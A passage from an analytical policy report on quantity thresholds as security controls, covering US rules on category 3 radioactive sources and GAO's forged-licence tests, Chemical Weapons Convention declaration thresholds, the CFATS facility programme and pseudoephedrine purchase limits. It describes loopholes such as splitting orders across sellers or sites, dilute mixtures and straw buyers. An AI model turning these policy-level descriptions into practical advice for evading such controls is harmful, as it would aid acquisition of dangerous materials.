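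Records of category 3 sources are much weaker. The tracking system does not cover these sources, and a seller may satisfy the rules by obtaining a copy of the buyer's licence. In 2022, 30 of the 39 participating states did not enter their category 3 licences in the national licensing database. In 2009, NRC staff recommended tracking category 3 sources, but the proposal failed because the commissioners split two to two.

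Checking whether a buyer may acquire another source requires data on what the buyer already holds, as well as the limits in its licence. NRC officials told GAO that licences were too complex for this check to be fully automated.

### Three undercover tests

GAO investigators have tested these controls by posing as companies that wanted radioactive material. In 2007 they obtained a real licence for one fictitious company, then used an altered version to get sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity. The NRC carried out GAO's three recommendations, though GAO later found that it had done so ineffectively for one of them.

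For the test reported in 2016, GAO set up three fictitious companies. The controls worked in two cases, but the third company received a licence. According to White (2016), an NRC health physicist, the investigators altered the licence and placed orders with two sellers that could have brought them twice the authorised amount. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that each order was for a category 3 quantity and that together they made up a category 2 quantity. The combined material would have required the stricter security described above, but the controls on category 3 sales gave neither seller a reason to apply it.

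In the 2022 test, GAO investigators skipped the application stage and used forged licences to order a category 3 quantity from two American companies, both of which sold and shipped it. The investigators refused the deliveries, so the material never left the control of the sellers and shippers. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers have to verify licences for those.

GAO's separate attempt to buy from abroad failed because the seller asked the state regulator about the licence, although no American rule required the seller to do so. The regulator saw that the licence was false and called the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and GAO gave up the purchase.

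These tests were too small to show how often a real criminal would succeed, and GAO's investigators had skills that many criminals lack. The 2022 test is the strongest evidence about sellers, because the material arrived. The 2016 test is better evidence about aggregation, because its orders added up to category 2, whereas in 2022 GAO only inferred that further purchases could have reached that level.

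The tests exposed two weaknesses that need different remedies. Forged licences would be much harder to use if every seller had to verify them. But a seller who verifies a licence learns only what the buyer may possess, not what the buyer has ordered elsewhere. Adding up orders across sellers requires a shared record of sales or holdings, and no national record exists for category 3.

### The dispute over cost

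In December 2021 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to write a rule requiring sellers to verify category 3 licences. They also accepted staff advice against the two measures that would have dealt with aggregation: adding category 3 sources to the tracking system, and imposing security requirements to stop licensees from collecting them into a category 2 quantity.

The staff delivered the verification rule a year later. It would have required sellers to check a buyer's licence through the NRC's system or with the authority that issued it. The commissioners deadlocked again. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists Hanson and Crowell in favour of the main provisions and Wright and Caputo against. NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) formally ended the effort that April.

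The objectors argued that the rule would burden thousands of licensees for little or no gain. Caputo, in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, put the net cost at $23.1 million, with more than 4,000 licensees affected, and called the rule "not cost justified". That is less than $6,000 per licensee, even if licensees paid all of it. Caputo also cited a 2017 staff assessment that found no case for extra controls, and a search of the NRC's database from January 2017 to February 2024 that found only one reported event involving a category 3 source. Wright (2024), in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, saw no evidence of a threat that would justify the measures.

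The low number of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sale to a buyer whose false licence nobody checked would look like any other and would not enter the database. Still, some of the known thefts do not support the rule either. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace, intending to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a standoff. Verifying buyers' licences would not have prevented the theft.

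Much of the disagreement is about which harms to count. The NRC considers deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with amounts far above category 3. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost business. It estimates that a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity could lead to hundreds of deaths from evacuations and cost billions of dollars. An accident at the University of Washington in May 2019 released about one curie of caesium-137, well under the category 3 threshold of 2.7 curies, and cost $156 million.

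If a dirty bomb cost $1 billion, a rule costing $23.1 million would pay for itself by lowering the chance of an attack by about 2.3 percentage points over the period the estimate covers. At $10 billion, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack, and the commissioners who voted no evidently thought it very small. But the NRC left out economic damage, which makes up most of the likely harm from a dirty bomb. GAO has the better argument on this point, though that does not show the rule would have prevented an attack.

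### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to track all category 3 material centrally, verify licences more strictly and take economic damage into account. According to GAO, the NRC had done nothing further about verification by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed its work on licences that are harder to forge and now expects to finish it in early 2027.

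The NRC has meanwhile proposed loosening the rules for larger quantities. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations in May 2025. In April 2026 the agency published *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposal that would affect about 80,000 quantities of material in use. Licensees would no longer have to confirm every week that their category 2 material is still there, or reinvestigate staff every ten years. They would have to coordinate with local police every three years instead of every year, unless conditions at the site changed.

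The NRC justifies ending the weekly check by arguing that workers use many category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, nearly every day and would notice if one disappeared. This argument is reasonable for a device in daily use but weaker for one stored between jobs. The NRC introduced the check to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. It now argues that the remaining duties to monitor the material and detect its removal are enough.

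The proposal's list of changes does not include the category thresholds or the single-barrier definition. The NRC had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026. The timing may matter, because the blog post *NRC Sends Modernizing Security for Nuclear Materials NPRM to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the agency has set parts of Part 37 to expire on 8 January 2027. The blog's author expected the new rule to extend that date for the first time.

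## Chemical precursors: declaration thresholds beneath a ban on purpose

Chemical factories handle thousands of tonnes of substances that could also be used to make poison gas. A cap low enough to hinder a poisoner would shut many of those factories, so governments instead banned toxic chemicals as weapons and set numerical thresholds that determine which sites must report their work and which ones inspectors may visit. These rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, collects the reports and sends the inspectors.

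### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against poisons and domestic policing.

Under Article II, the exemption lasts only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so quantity matters even where no threshold exists. A small laboratory could probably explain having a litre of a toxic reagent, but having forty drums of it would itself be evidence against the laboratory.

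The criterion does not depend on a list, so it also covers unlisted substances. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that is on none of the Convention's lists. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the director-general reported replying that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

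A ban based on purpose does little to help inspectors decide where to look, because the operator of nearly any chemical plant can cite an innocent purpose. The Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and their thresholds narrow the search.

### The schedules

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) places toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, in Schedule 1. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A residual category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

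| Chemicals | Site must declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
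| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Most of these thresholds only trigger a duty to report. A firm may make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical if it declares the production, but making any amount for a weapon is a crime.

Schedule 1 is different, because it contains a true possession cap. *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits each state to holding one tonne at any time, for permitted purposes only, and to acquiring one tonne in any year. Both limits are necessary, because a state can exceed the annual limit while staying under the stock limit. A state that starts the year with 0.2 tonnes, then three times makes half a tonne and uses it up, never holds more than 0.7 tonnes but makes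 1.5 tonnes. The stock limit adds all Schedule 1 chemicals together by weight, although some are far more toxic than others. The American rule on radioactive sources avoids this problem by dividing the quantity of each material by that material's own threshold.

The annex also limits equipment. A state must make nearly all its Schedule 1 chemicals at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and production lines must not run continuously. A state may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and further ones to make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. The vessel limits slow any attempt to break the one-tonne ceiling, much as the sixteen-chip threshold would slow a secret training run.

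A national ceiling doesn't set a limit for each laboratory, so governments have to divide it up. Britain does this by licensing organisations to produce, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to keep the country's total under a tonne. Eleven organisations received licences in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

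### Sites, years and mixtures

Above laboratory scale, the basic unit for declarations is the "plant site". The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines this as a local group of one or more plants under one operational control, along with shared offices, warehouses and laboratories. A company that makes 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at each of two sites 50 kilometres apart declares neither, because each is below the 30-tonne threshold.

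National totals fill part of this gap. The *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges each state to report how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. States differ in how much data they collect. India's national authority, NACWC, applies weight thresholds to the national total. Britain collects reports of any amount, and 253 organisations below the site thresholds reported in 2025. Only nine British organisations were above the Schedule 2 threshold, and none was above the Schedule 3 threshold. Most British organisations that deal in these chemicals therefore fall below the threshold at which the OPCW learns of an individual site.

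The time rule is stricter for Schedule 2 than for Schedule 3. A site must declare if it exceeded the Schedule 2 threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the next one count. Suppose a plastics factory has this record with a part B chemical, for which the thresholds are 1 tonne to declare and 10 tonnes for inspection:

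| Year | Amount processed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 tonnes |
| 2025 | 0.6 tonnes |
| 2026 | None |
| 2027 | None planned |

In early 2027 the factory must still declare, because it processed 4 tonnes in 2024. Inspectors cannot visit it under the routine rules, because it has never processed more than 10 tonnes in a year. A year later the three-year window covers 2025 to 2027, when the factory processed at most 0.6 tonnes a year, so it no longer has to declare. If it then planned to process 12 tonnes in the following year, it would have to declare the plan at least 60 days before that year began, and inspectors could visit before it had processed any of the 12 tonnes.

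The window stops a firm from avoiding declaration by working only in alternate years. But it does not add up quantities across years, so a factory that processed 0.9 tonnes every year would never have to declare.

Many products contain a little of a scheduled chemical, and declaring them all would overwhelm the system. The annex exempts mixtures with a low concentration unless the ease of recovering the chemical, and its total weight, create a risk. Governments agreed in 2000 to set the limit at 30% for Schedule 3 and part B of Schedule 2, but did not agree on 1% for part A until 2009. If the plastics factory had used its 4 tonnes in the form of 16 tonnes of a 25% solution, it would have had nothing to declare. With 16 tonnes of a 35% solution, it would have had to make a declaration, counting the 5.6 tonnes of the chemical in the solution.

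### Who declares and whom inspectors visit

The OPCW (2025) reported that governments had declared 5,502 facilities at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were large enough for routine inspection. Most of the difference is in Schedule 2, where the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold and half the declared sites fall below it.

| Type | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
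|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit an inspectable Schedule 2 site about every five and a half years, a plant in the residual class every 32 years on average, and a Schedule 3 site every 37. Actual intervals vary because sites are selected partly at random and partly by risk. Inspections are concentrated on the chemicals closest to weapons, and for the rest they can work only as a deterrent.

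The organisation carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic and recovered to 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. Member states have approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026 the director-general warned that rising travel costs and insecurity in some countries might prevent the organisation from completing the 2026 plan.

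The declarations vary in quality. Inspectors recommended that governments supply further information after 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, and three inspections were of plants that should not have been on the list of inspectable sites. Trade figures are less reliable still. Exporting and importing states each report their transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare them, but the two reports did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers (70%) above the declaration threshold in 2023. Most mismatches probably come from clerical differences, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, but there are so many that a false report is hard to spot.

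Late filing is another problem. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 21 of the 90 states with something to declare for 2024 missed the deadline.

The Convention's routine inspections cover only places that governments have declared. To address suspicions about undeclared places, any member state may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. By late 2025 no state had ever asked for one.

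### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway and killed at least thirteen more. Its members had bought tonnes of ordinary industrial chemicals through front companies and built a production plant on the cult's land near Mount Fuji. Japan had signed the Convention in 1993 but had not ratified it, the treaty was not yet in force anywhere, and no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin.

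The thresholds probably would not have exposed the cult. They apply to the amount a site produces and, for Schedule 2 chemicals, the amount it processes or consumes. Buying and using a Schedule 3 chemical within the country triggers no declaration, whatever the amount. The Convention also does not limit how much one customer may buy, whereas American law limits purchases of cold medicine at the pharmacy counter.

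A manufacturer that sold to one of the front companies would have had to declare its own production if the quantity was large enough. For Schedule 2, the annex requires the manufacturer to state only whether it sold to "other industry, trader or other destination" and, if possible, what the final products were. In that declaration, a sale to the cult would have looked the same as a sale to any trading firm.

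Negotiators chose the thresholds with national arsenals in mind. An army needs many tonnes of poison gas, but Aum Shinrikyo used only a few kilograms in its attack on the Tokyo subway. A threshold suited to armies will usually miss a group that wants to kill dozens of people, and one low enough to catch such a group would also cover much of ordinary chemistry.

Writing the general purpose criterion into Japanese law would have helped more. Neighbours of the cult's compound complained of foul smells in July 1994, and by November the police had found sarin residue in soil nearby. They did not raid the compound until two days after the subway attack. If preparing chemical weapons in any quantity had been a crime, the police would have had clear grounds for a search months earlier, though they were also cautious about confronting a registered religious body. Japan's parliament banned making and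 possessing sarin within weeks of the attack, and the government ratified the Convention in September 1995.

### Isopropanol for Syria

Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make sarin. It is not on any of the schedules. In 2013, during the Syrian civil war, the European Union began to require a licence to send isopropanol to Syria at a concentration of 95% or more. The rule did not cover weaker products such as ordinary rubbing alcohol.

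Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies shipped 168 tonnes of isopropanol above that concentration without licences. The Belgian magazine *Knack* and Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence from the war, made the case public in April 2018. The companies said they had not known they needed licences, their customers were long-standing private buyers, and customs officers had let the goods through. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted all three companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

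The case was simpler to prosecute than one under the general purpose criterion, because customs authorities had to show only what was in the containers, where they went and that no licence existed. They did not have to prove that anyone meant to make a weapon, and the trial did not establish that any of the isopropanol went into one. The rule covered any quantity of isopropanol above the stated concentration, so dividing the goods among some two dozen shipments gave the companies no legal advantage.

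However, nobody enforced the rule at the port, and the shipments continued for about two years. A customs officer could have applied it using the paperwork, which recorded both the product and the destination. The clear threshold made it easy to convict the exporters afterwards but did little to stop the shipments.

Syria also shows the limits of government declarations. It joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and its investigators found that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, its former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed their visit until January 2026. When the inspectors arrived, officials told them the cylinders had gone to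 a scrapyard a month earlier.

### The American facility programme

The Convention is aimed at states that might build weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal chemicals from a factory or blow up a chemical tank near a town. In 2006 Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which the Department of Homeland Security issued the next year.

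The department listed some 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a screening threshold quantity. These thresholds applied to the amount a facility possessed at one time, whereas the Convention's mostly apply to the amount it makes or uses in a year. Any facility that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online questionnaire about its holdings.

One chemical could have several thresholds, depending on the danger. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) where the concern was a toxic cloud, and 500 pounds where it was theft. Facilities checking the theft threshold counted only chlorine in containers fit for transport, because a thief could not take a fixed tank. The American rule on radioactive sources behind a single locked door is likewise based on what a thief could take. For the most dangerous agents, the department set a single threshold of 100 grams for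 their combined weight.

Facilities that passed a threshold had to report to the department, which used their answers to estimate the risk at each site. It placed the riskiest in four tiers, and only these had to write security plans and accept inspections. More than 40,000 facilities reported over the life of the programme, and about 3,200 counted as high-risk in 2023. A simple quantity test thus narrowed the field, so analysts had to assess only a small share of facilities in detail.

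Officials told Congress that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of listed chemicals after the programme began. If the figure is accurate, these changes may be the programme's largest effect, since a site cannot lose a chemical it does not hold. Some of the danger may have moved elsewhere, for instance to suppliers that made more frequent deliveries.

The system depended on owners to report their holdings. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed fifteen people. The owners had told state health officials that the depot held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, more than 200 times the federal screening threshold. They had never sent the federal questionnaire, and the Department of Homeland Security did not know that the site existed. Nobody had compared the state's records with the federal list. Congress had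 also exempted public water systems, many of which store chlorine, and the department had indefinitely postponed reporting for most farms.

The programme's legal authority was temporary, and Congress had renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had taken over the programme, could no longer require reports, inspect sites or enforce security plans. It also stopped checking facilities' staff against the terrorist watch list, which it had been doing for about 9,000 names a month.

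The regulations still existed, but no one had the authority to enforce them. Congress had still not restored that authority by July 2025, two years after it lapsed, and the agency could only advise companies that asked. More than a third of its earlier inspections had found at least one security gap. No chemical attack on an American facility occurred in those two years, but such attacks are so rare that this is little evidence of whether the programme had been preventing them.

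The agency still held years of reports on who kept which chemicals and how they guarded them. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the online system that held these reports. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned companies that their questionnaires and security plans might have been exposed. A register that officials use to find dangerous holdings could also help a thief find them.

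## Pseudoephedrine: daily and monthly limits at the pharmacy counter

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines. Criminals can turn it into methamphetamine, so American law limits how much one person may buy. Unlike the chemical rules described above, which apply mainly to factories and warehouses, these limits apply to individual customers, and pharmacists enforce them across tens of millions of sales a year.

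The limits aim to reduce the supply of methamphetamine and to get rid of the home laboratories where people make it, which catch fire, explode and leave toxic waste. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), police reported more than 21,000 children affected by such laboratories between 2002 and 2011. Roughly speaking, the limits achieved the second aim but not the first.

### Thresholds and exemptions

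Congress began to regulate pseudoephedrine in 1988. For the next eighteen years, each federal rule left out some source of the drug, and producers moved to it. The table follows the history in Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*

| Federal act | What it restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk powder | Tablets and other finished products |
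| 1993 | Ephedrine tablets (a closely related drug) | Pseudoephedrine medicines |
| 1996 | Sales of more than 24 g | Tablets in blister packs |
| 2000 | Sales of more than 9 g | Tablets in blister packs |
| 2005 (in force 2006) | More than 3.6 g a day or 9 g in 30 days per person | Several people buying for one producer |

The 1996 and 2000 thresholds applied to each sale separately. A customer who bought 20 g in the morning and 20 g in the afternoon stayed under the 24 g threshold both times. Lowering the threshold to 9 g made splitting purchases more tedious but still allowed it.

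The exemption for blister packs, the foil-backed cards from which a patient pushes out tablets one at a time, was a larger gap. Criminals were willing to push out thousands of tablets this way, contrary to the assumption behind the exemption, and many home laboratories came to depend on ordinary boxes of cold medicine.

In 2004, before Congress acted, Oklahoma required pharmacists to keep these medicines behind the counter, ask for photo identification and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed their own laws by November 2005. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then set the present national limits and ended the blister-pack exemption. A shop may sell one customer no more than 3.6 g a day, and a customer may buy no more than 9 g in total in any 30 days. The seller must keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check identification and record each buyer's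 name and address along with the product, quantity and time. States may set stricter limits, and by 2013 five had a lower monthly limit.

The limits allow for what a patient might need. The maximum adult dose is 240 mg a day, or 7.2 g over thirty days, so even a patient who takes that dose every day stays within the 9 g monthly limit. A smaller amount of pseudoephedrine still makes methamphetamine, just less of it, so 9 g is not a physical minimum like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

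### The supply shock of 1995

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had its greatest success at the wholesale level. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the *Oregonian* newspaper, reports that only nine factories worldwide make ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the raw ingredients for methamphetamine. In 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients American methamphetamine producers used.

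*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled afterward and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and drug use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, which counts against the common belief that methamphetamine causes much of both.

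The effect was brief. According to *The War on Drugs*, the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to theirs within eighteen months. The study relies mainly on changes over time, so in principle something else could have caused them, but that is hard to believe when the shock was so sudden and affected so many separate measures. The short duration is probably the more useful finding for policy, since it shows how quickly producers found new suppliers even after losing half of their old ones.

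### What the counter limits achieved

Police reported 24,155 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, including dump sites and abandoned equipment as well as working laboratories. By 2007 the number had fallen to 6,951. The decline began before most of the new sales laws took effect, so the totals alone cannot show how much the laws contributed.

Thirty-five states restricted pseudoephedrine sales between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated the effect of these laws by comparing, for each month, states that had already acted with states that had not, while allowing for each state's own underlying trend. After a law took effect, police found about five fewer methamphetamine laboratories a month in the average state, a 36% fall from 13.9. The states that acted showed no unusual trend in the year before their laws, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the drop.

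The number of laboratories may have fallen by a larger percentage than discoveries did, because police in some places used the new logbooks to decide whose homes to visit. If a law halved the number of laboratories but made each remaining one 10% more likely to be found, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

The study found no matching change in the drug market. Estimated price changes ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 per gram, against an average price of $49, and none was statistically significant. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not fall, nor did arrests for drug possession or sale. The workplace tests end in April 2006, too early to show much about the states that acted last, but the hospital records run through 2007.

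Imports are the likely explanation. The DEA estimated that laboratories making less than ten pounds at a time supplied about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. The researchers estimated that production capacity fell by about a quarter. If the smaller laboratories' output fell by as much, the national supply would have fallen by less than a tenth, a loss that Mexican producers could easily have replaced. *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?* (Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive, 2011) had earlier reported mixed results for the 9 g threshold in the 2000 act and a stricter Californian rule.

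### From paper logbooks to NPLEx

The 2005 act limited a person's total purchases across all shops, but it let shops keep their records on paper, and each logbook covered only one shop. A customer who bought 2.4 g at each of four pharmacies in one afternoon would have 9.6 g, more than either the daily or the monthly limit, but each logbook would show a single lawful sale. To catch him, an officer would have had to go from shop to shop and compare the pages, so nobody could enforce the total limit in time to stop a sale.

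The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic system, applies it while the customer waits. The pharmacist enters the buyer's details, and the system adds up that person's purchases at every pharmacy in every participating state. If the new sale would break a limit, the system displays an instruction to refuse it. The customer in the example would be refused at the second shop, where his total for the day would reach 4.8 g. A pharmacist can override the refusal in special circumstances, such as a threat of violence.

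The medicines' manufacturers pay for NPLEx through their trade association, and states use it for free. The companies had a good commercial reason to offer this, since the main alternative under discussion was requiring a prescription, and sales fell by about three-quarters in a state that did so. GAO warned that the industry's support might not last.

In 2011, when 11 states used the system, it recorded 15.5 million purchases and blocked another 435,406 that would have supplied about 1.1 tonnes of pseudoephedrine. In the first seven months of 2012, when 17 states used it, it blocked 500,031. It refused a little under 3% of attempted purchases in both periods. These figures do not measure how much methamphetamine production the system prevented. Some of the blocked buyers were too young or had a relevant drug conviction, and others were presumably patients who had lost track of when they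 last bought a box. A determined buyer who was refused could also send somebody else.

Blocking sales could also make police investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that recorded illegal purchases without preventing them, so officers could identify people who had gone over the limit and use the offence to get a search warrant. After the switch to NPLEx, the same people stayed just under the limit and looked like ordinary buyers. Some officers told GAO that this had slowed investigations. Others found NPLEx useful, particularly for watching known suspects. In one Tennessee case, the system emailed a drug task force when a suspect bought pseudoephedrine, and officers found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

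### Group buying

NPLEx totals purchases for each person but not across people buying for the same producer. If ten people each buy 9 g in a month and one of them collects it all, the group has 90 g and nobody has exceeded a limit. Police call this "smurfing", and the other nine are straw buyers. Buying any amount of the medicine to make methamphetamine is a crime, but prosecutors have to prove the purpose. Federal cash-reporting law, by contrast, makes the splitting itself an offence.

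A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy could sell for $30 to $100, enough profit for organisers to recruit students, homeless people and the elderly to buy for them. Some groups also used false identities. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity documents over nine months to buy 664 g of pseudoephedrine, or about one month's allowance (9 g) per document. The tracking system had blocked one of their purchases.

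The problem grew worse from about 2007, when many users began making very small batches for themselves, which took less pseudoephedrine than the older methods. More than 87% of the laboratories of known size that police seized between 2008 and 2011 could make less than two ounces per batch. The legal limits stayed the same, so a few friends' allowances covered more of what a producer needed. Scher and colleagues expect the same problem with the sixteen-chip threshold as training methods improve.

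Methamphetamine laboratory incidents more than doubled, from 6,951 in 2007 to 15,314 in 2010. Officials blamed group buying and smaller batches. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) also cite Mexico's restrictions on pseudoephedrine and ephedrine imports in 2008 and 2009, which gave American producers an opportunity (*Is Mississippi’s prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*).

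### Prescription-only in Oregon and Mississippi

Two states, Oregon and Mississippi, went further by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine, Oregon from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. A doctor could prescribe any amount, so these states in effect replaced the numerical limit with the doctor's judgement about each patient. About 63 cities and counties in Missouri passed similar rules.

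GAO compared these states with Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, which had used electronic tracking the longest. The table adds three neighbouring states from GAO's data.

| State | Rule | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Tracking from 2008 | 616 | 310 | 743 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 329 | 114 | 784 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 1,751 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,326 |
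| Oregon | Prescription from 2006 | 232 | 43 | 17 | 11 |
| Washington | Tracking from late 2011 | 547 | 240 | 70 | 33 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from 2010 | 359 | 182 | 960 | 321 |
| Alabama | Tracking from 2011 | 529 | 249 | 673 | 293 |
| Louisiana | Tracking from 2010 | 144 | 54 | 163 | 70 |

The numbers are laboratory incidents reported to the DEA. The 2011 numbers are probably too low, because the DEA's money for cleaning up laboratories ran out between February and September, which gave police less reason to report the laboratories they found.

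Tracking did not bring the laboratories under control in Kentucky, Oklahoma or Tennessee. There might have been even more of them without it, though, since incidents were rising across the South and Midwest at the time.

Between 2005 and 2011, laboratory incidents fell by 95% in Oregon, which introduced a prescription rule, and by 94% in Washington, which had none. GAO's statistical model, which adjusted for police numbers, drug arrests, population and distance from Mexico, still attributed a fall of more than 90% to the Oregon rule. Two studies published in 2012 had found no such effect. A second method that GAO used as a check also suggested that the rule reduced incidents, but it matched Oregon's earlier history too poorly to measure the size of the effect. Oregon had so few laboratories left by 2006 that even a large percentage fall would have meant a small number of laboratories, so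 I would not put much weight on the percentage either way.

Mississippi is a better test, because it had many laboratories when the rule began. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places chosen to match its record before the law. Kentucky, Tennessee, Missouri and the District of Columbia made up nearly all of it. In the two years after the change, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, compared with 3,403 in the synthetic one, a difference of 2,637, or 77%. The researchers then repeated the calculation for every other state in their pool as if it had passed the law, and none showed as large an effect relative to how well the model fitted.

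The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Laboratory incidents were rising sharply in Kentucky and Tennessee, but between 2009 and 2011 they fell by more than half in Alabama, Louisiana and Arkansas, compared with two-thirds in Mississippi. Measured against those three neighbours, the reduction from the prescription rule was much smaller than 77%. However, seizures in Mississippi began to drop sharply in mid-2010, months before the DEA's clean-up money ran out, so a lapse in reporting cannot explain the whole fall. The rule probably closed many laboratories, but how many is uncertain.

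Buyers could also cross the state line. In less than a year, people with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states, and people with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 after the states around them joined NPLEx. Some were surely patients, but whenever Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine behind a laboratory incident, it had come from a neighbouring state, usually Washington. Arkansas responded in 2011 by requiring a prescription from most buyers without Arkansas identification. In 2012, Alabama passed a law requiring residents of prescription-only states to show a prescription in Alabama too.

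Cunningham and colleagues found that the Mississippi rule had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine, which they used as a sign of scarcity because they had no usable data on how many people took the drug. They point out that a small laboratory makes at most 200 doses at a time and that about 80% of the methamphetamine Americans used came from Mexico. In 2005, cleaning up small laboratories cost about $29 million nationwide, and injuries and deaths from them cost about $32 million, together about a quarter of 1% of methamphetamine's total social cost of $23 billion.

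That comparison leaves out some of the harm to families. Tennessee alone spent about $70 million on foster care for children it removed from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011. In Mississippi, the number of children officials recorded as endangered by drugs fell by 81% in the rule's first year. Closing a laboratory mattered a great deal to those children, even if the price of the drug stayed the same.

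### Methamphetamine without pseudoephedrine

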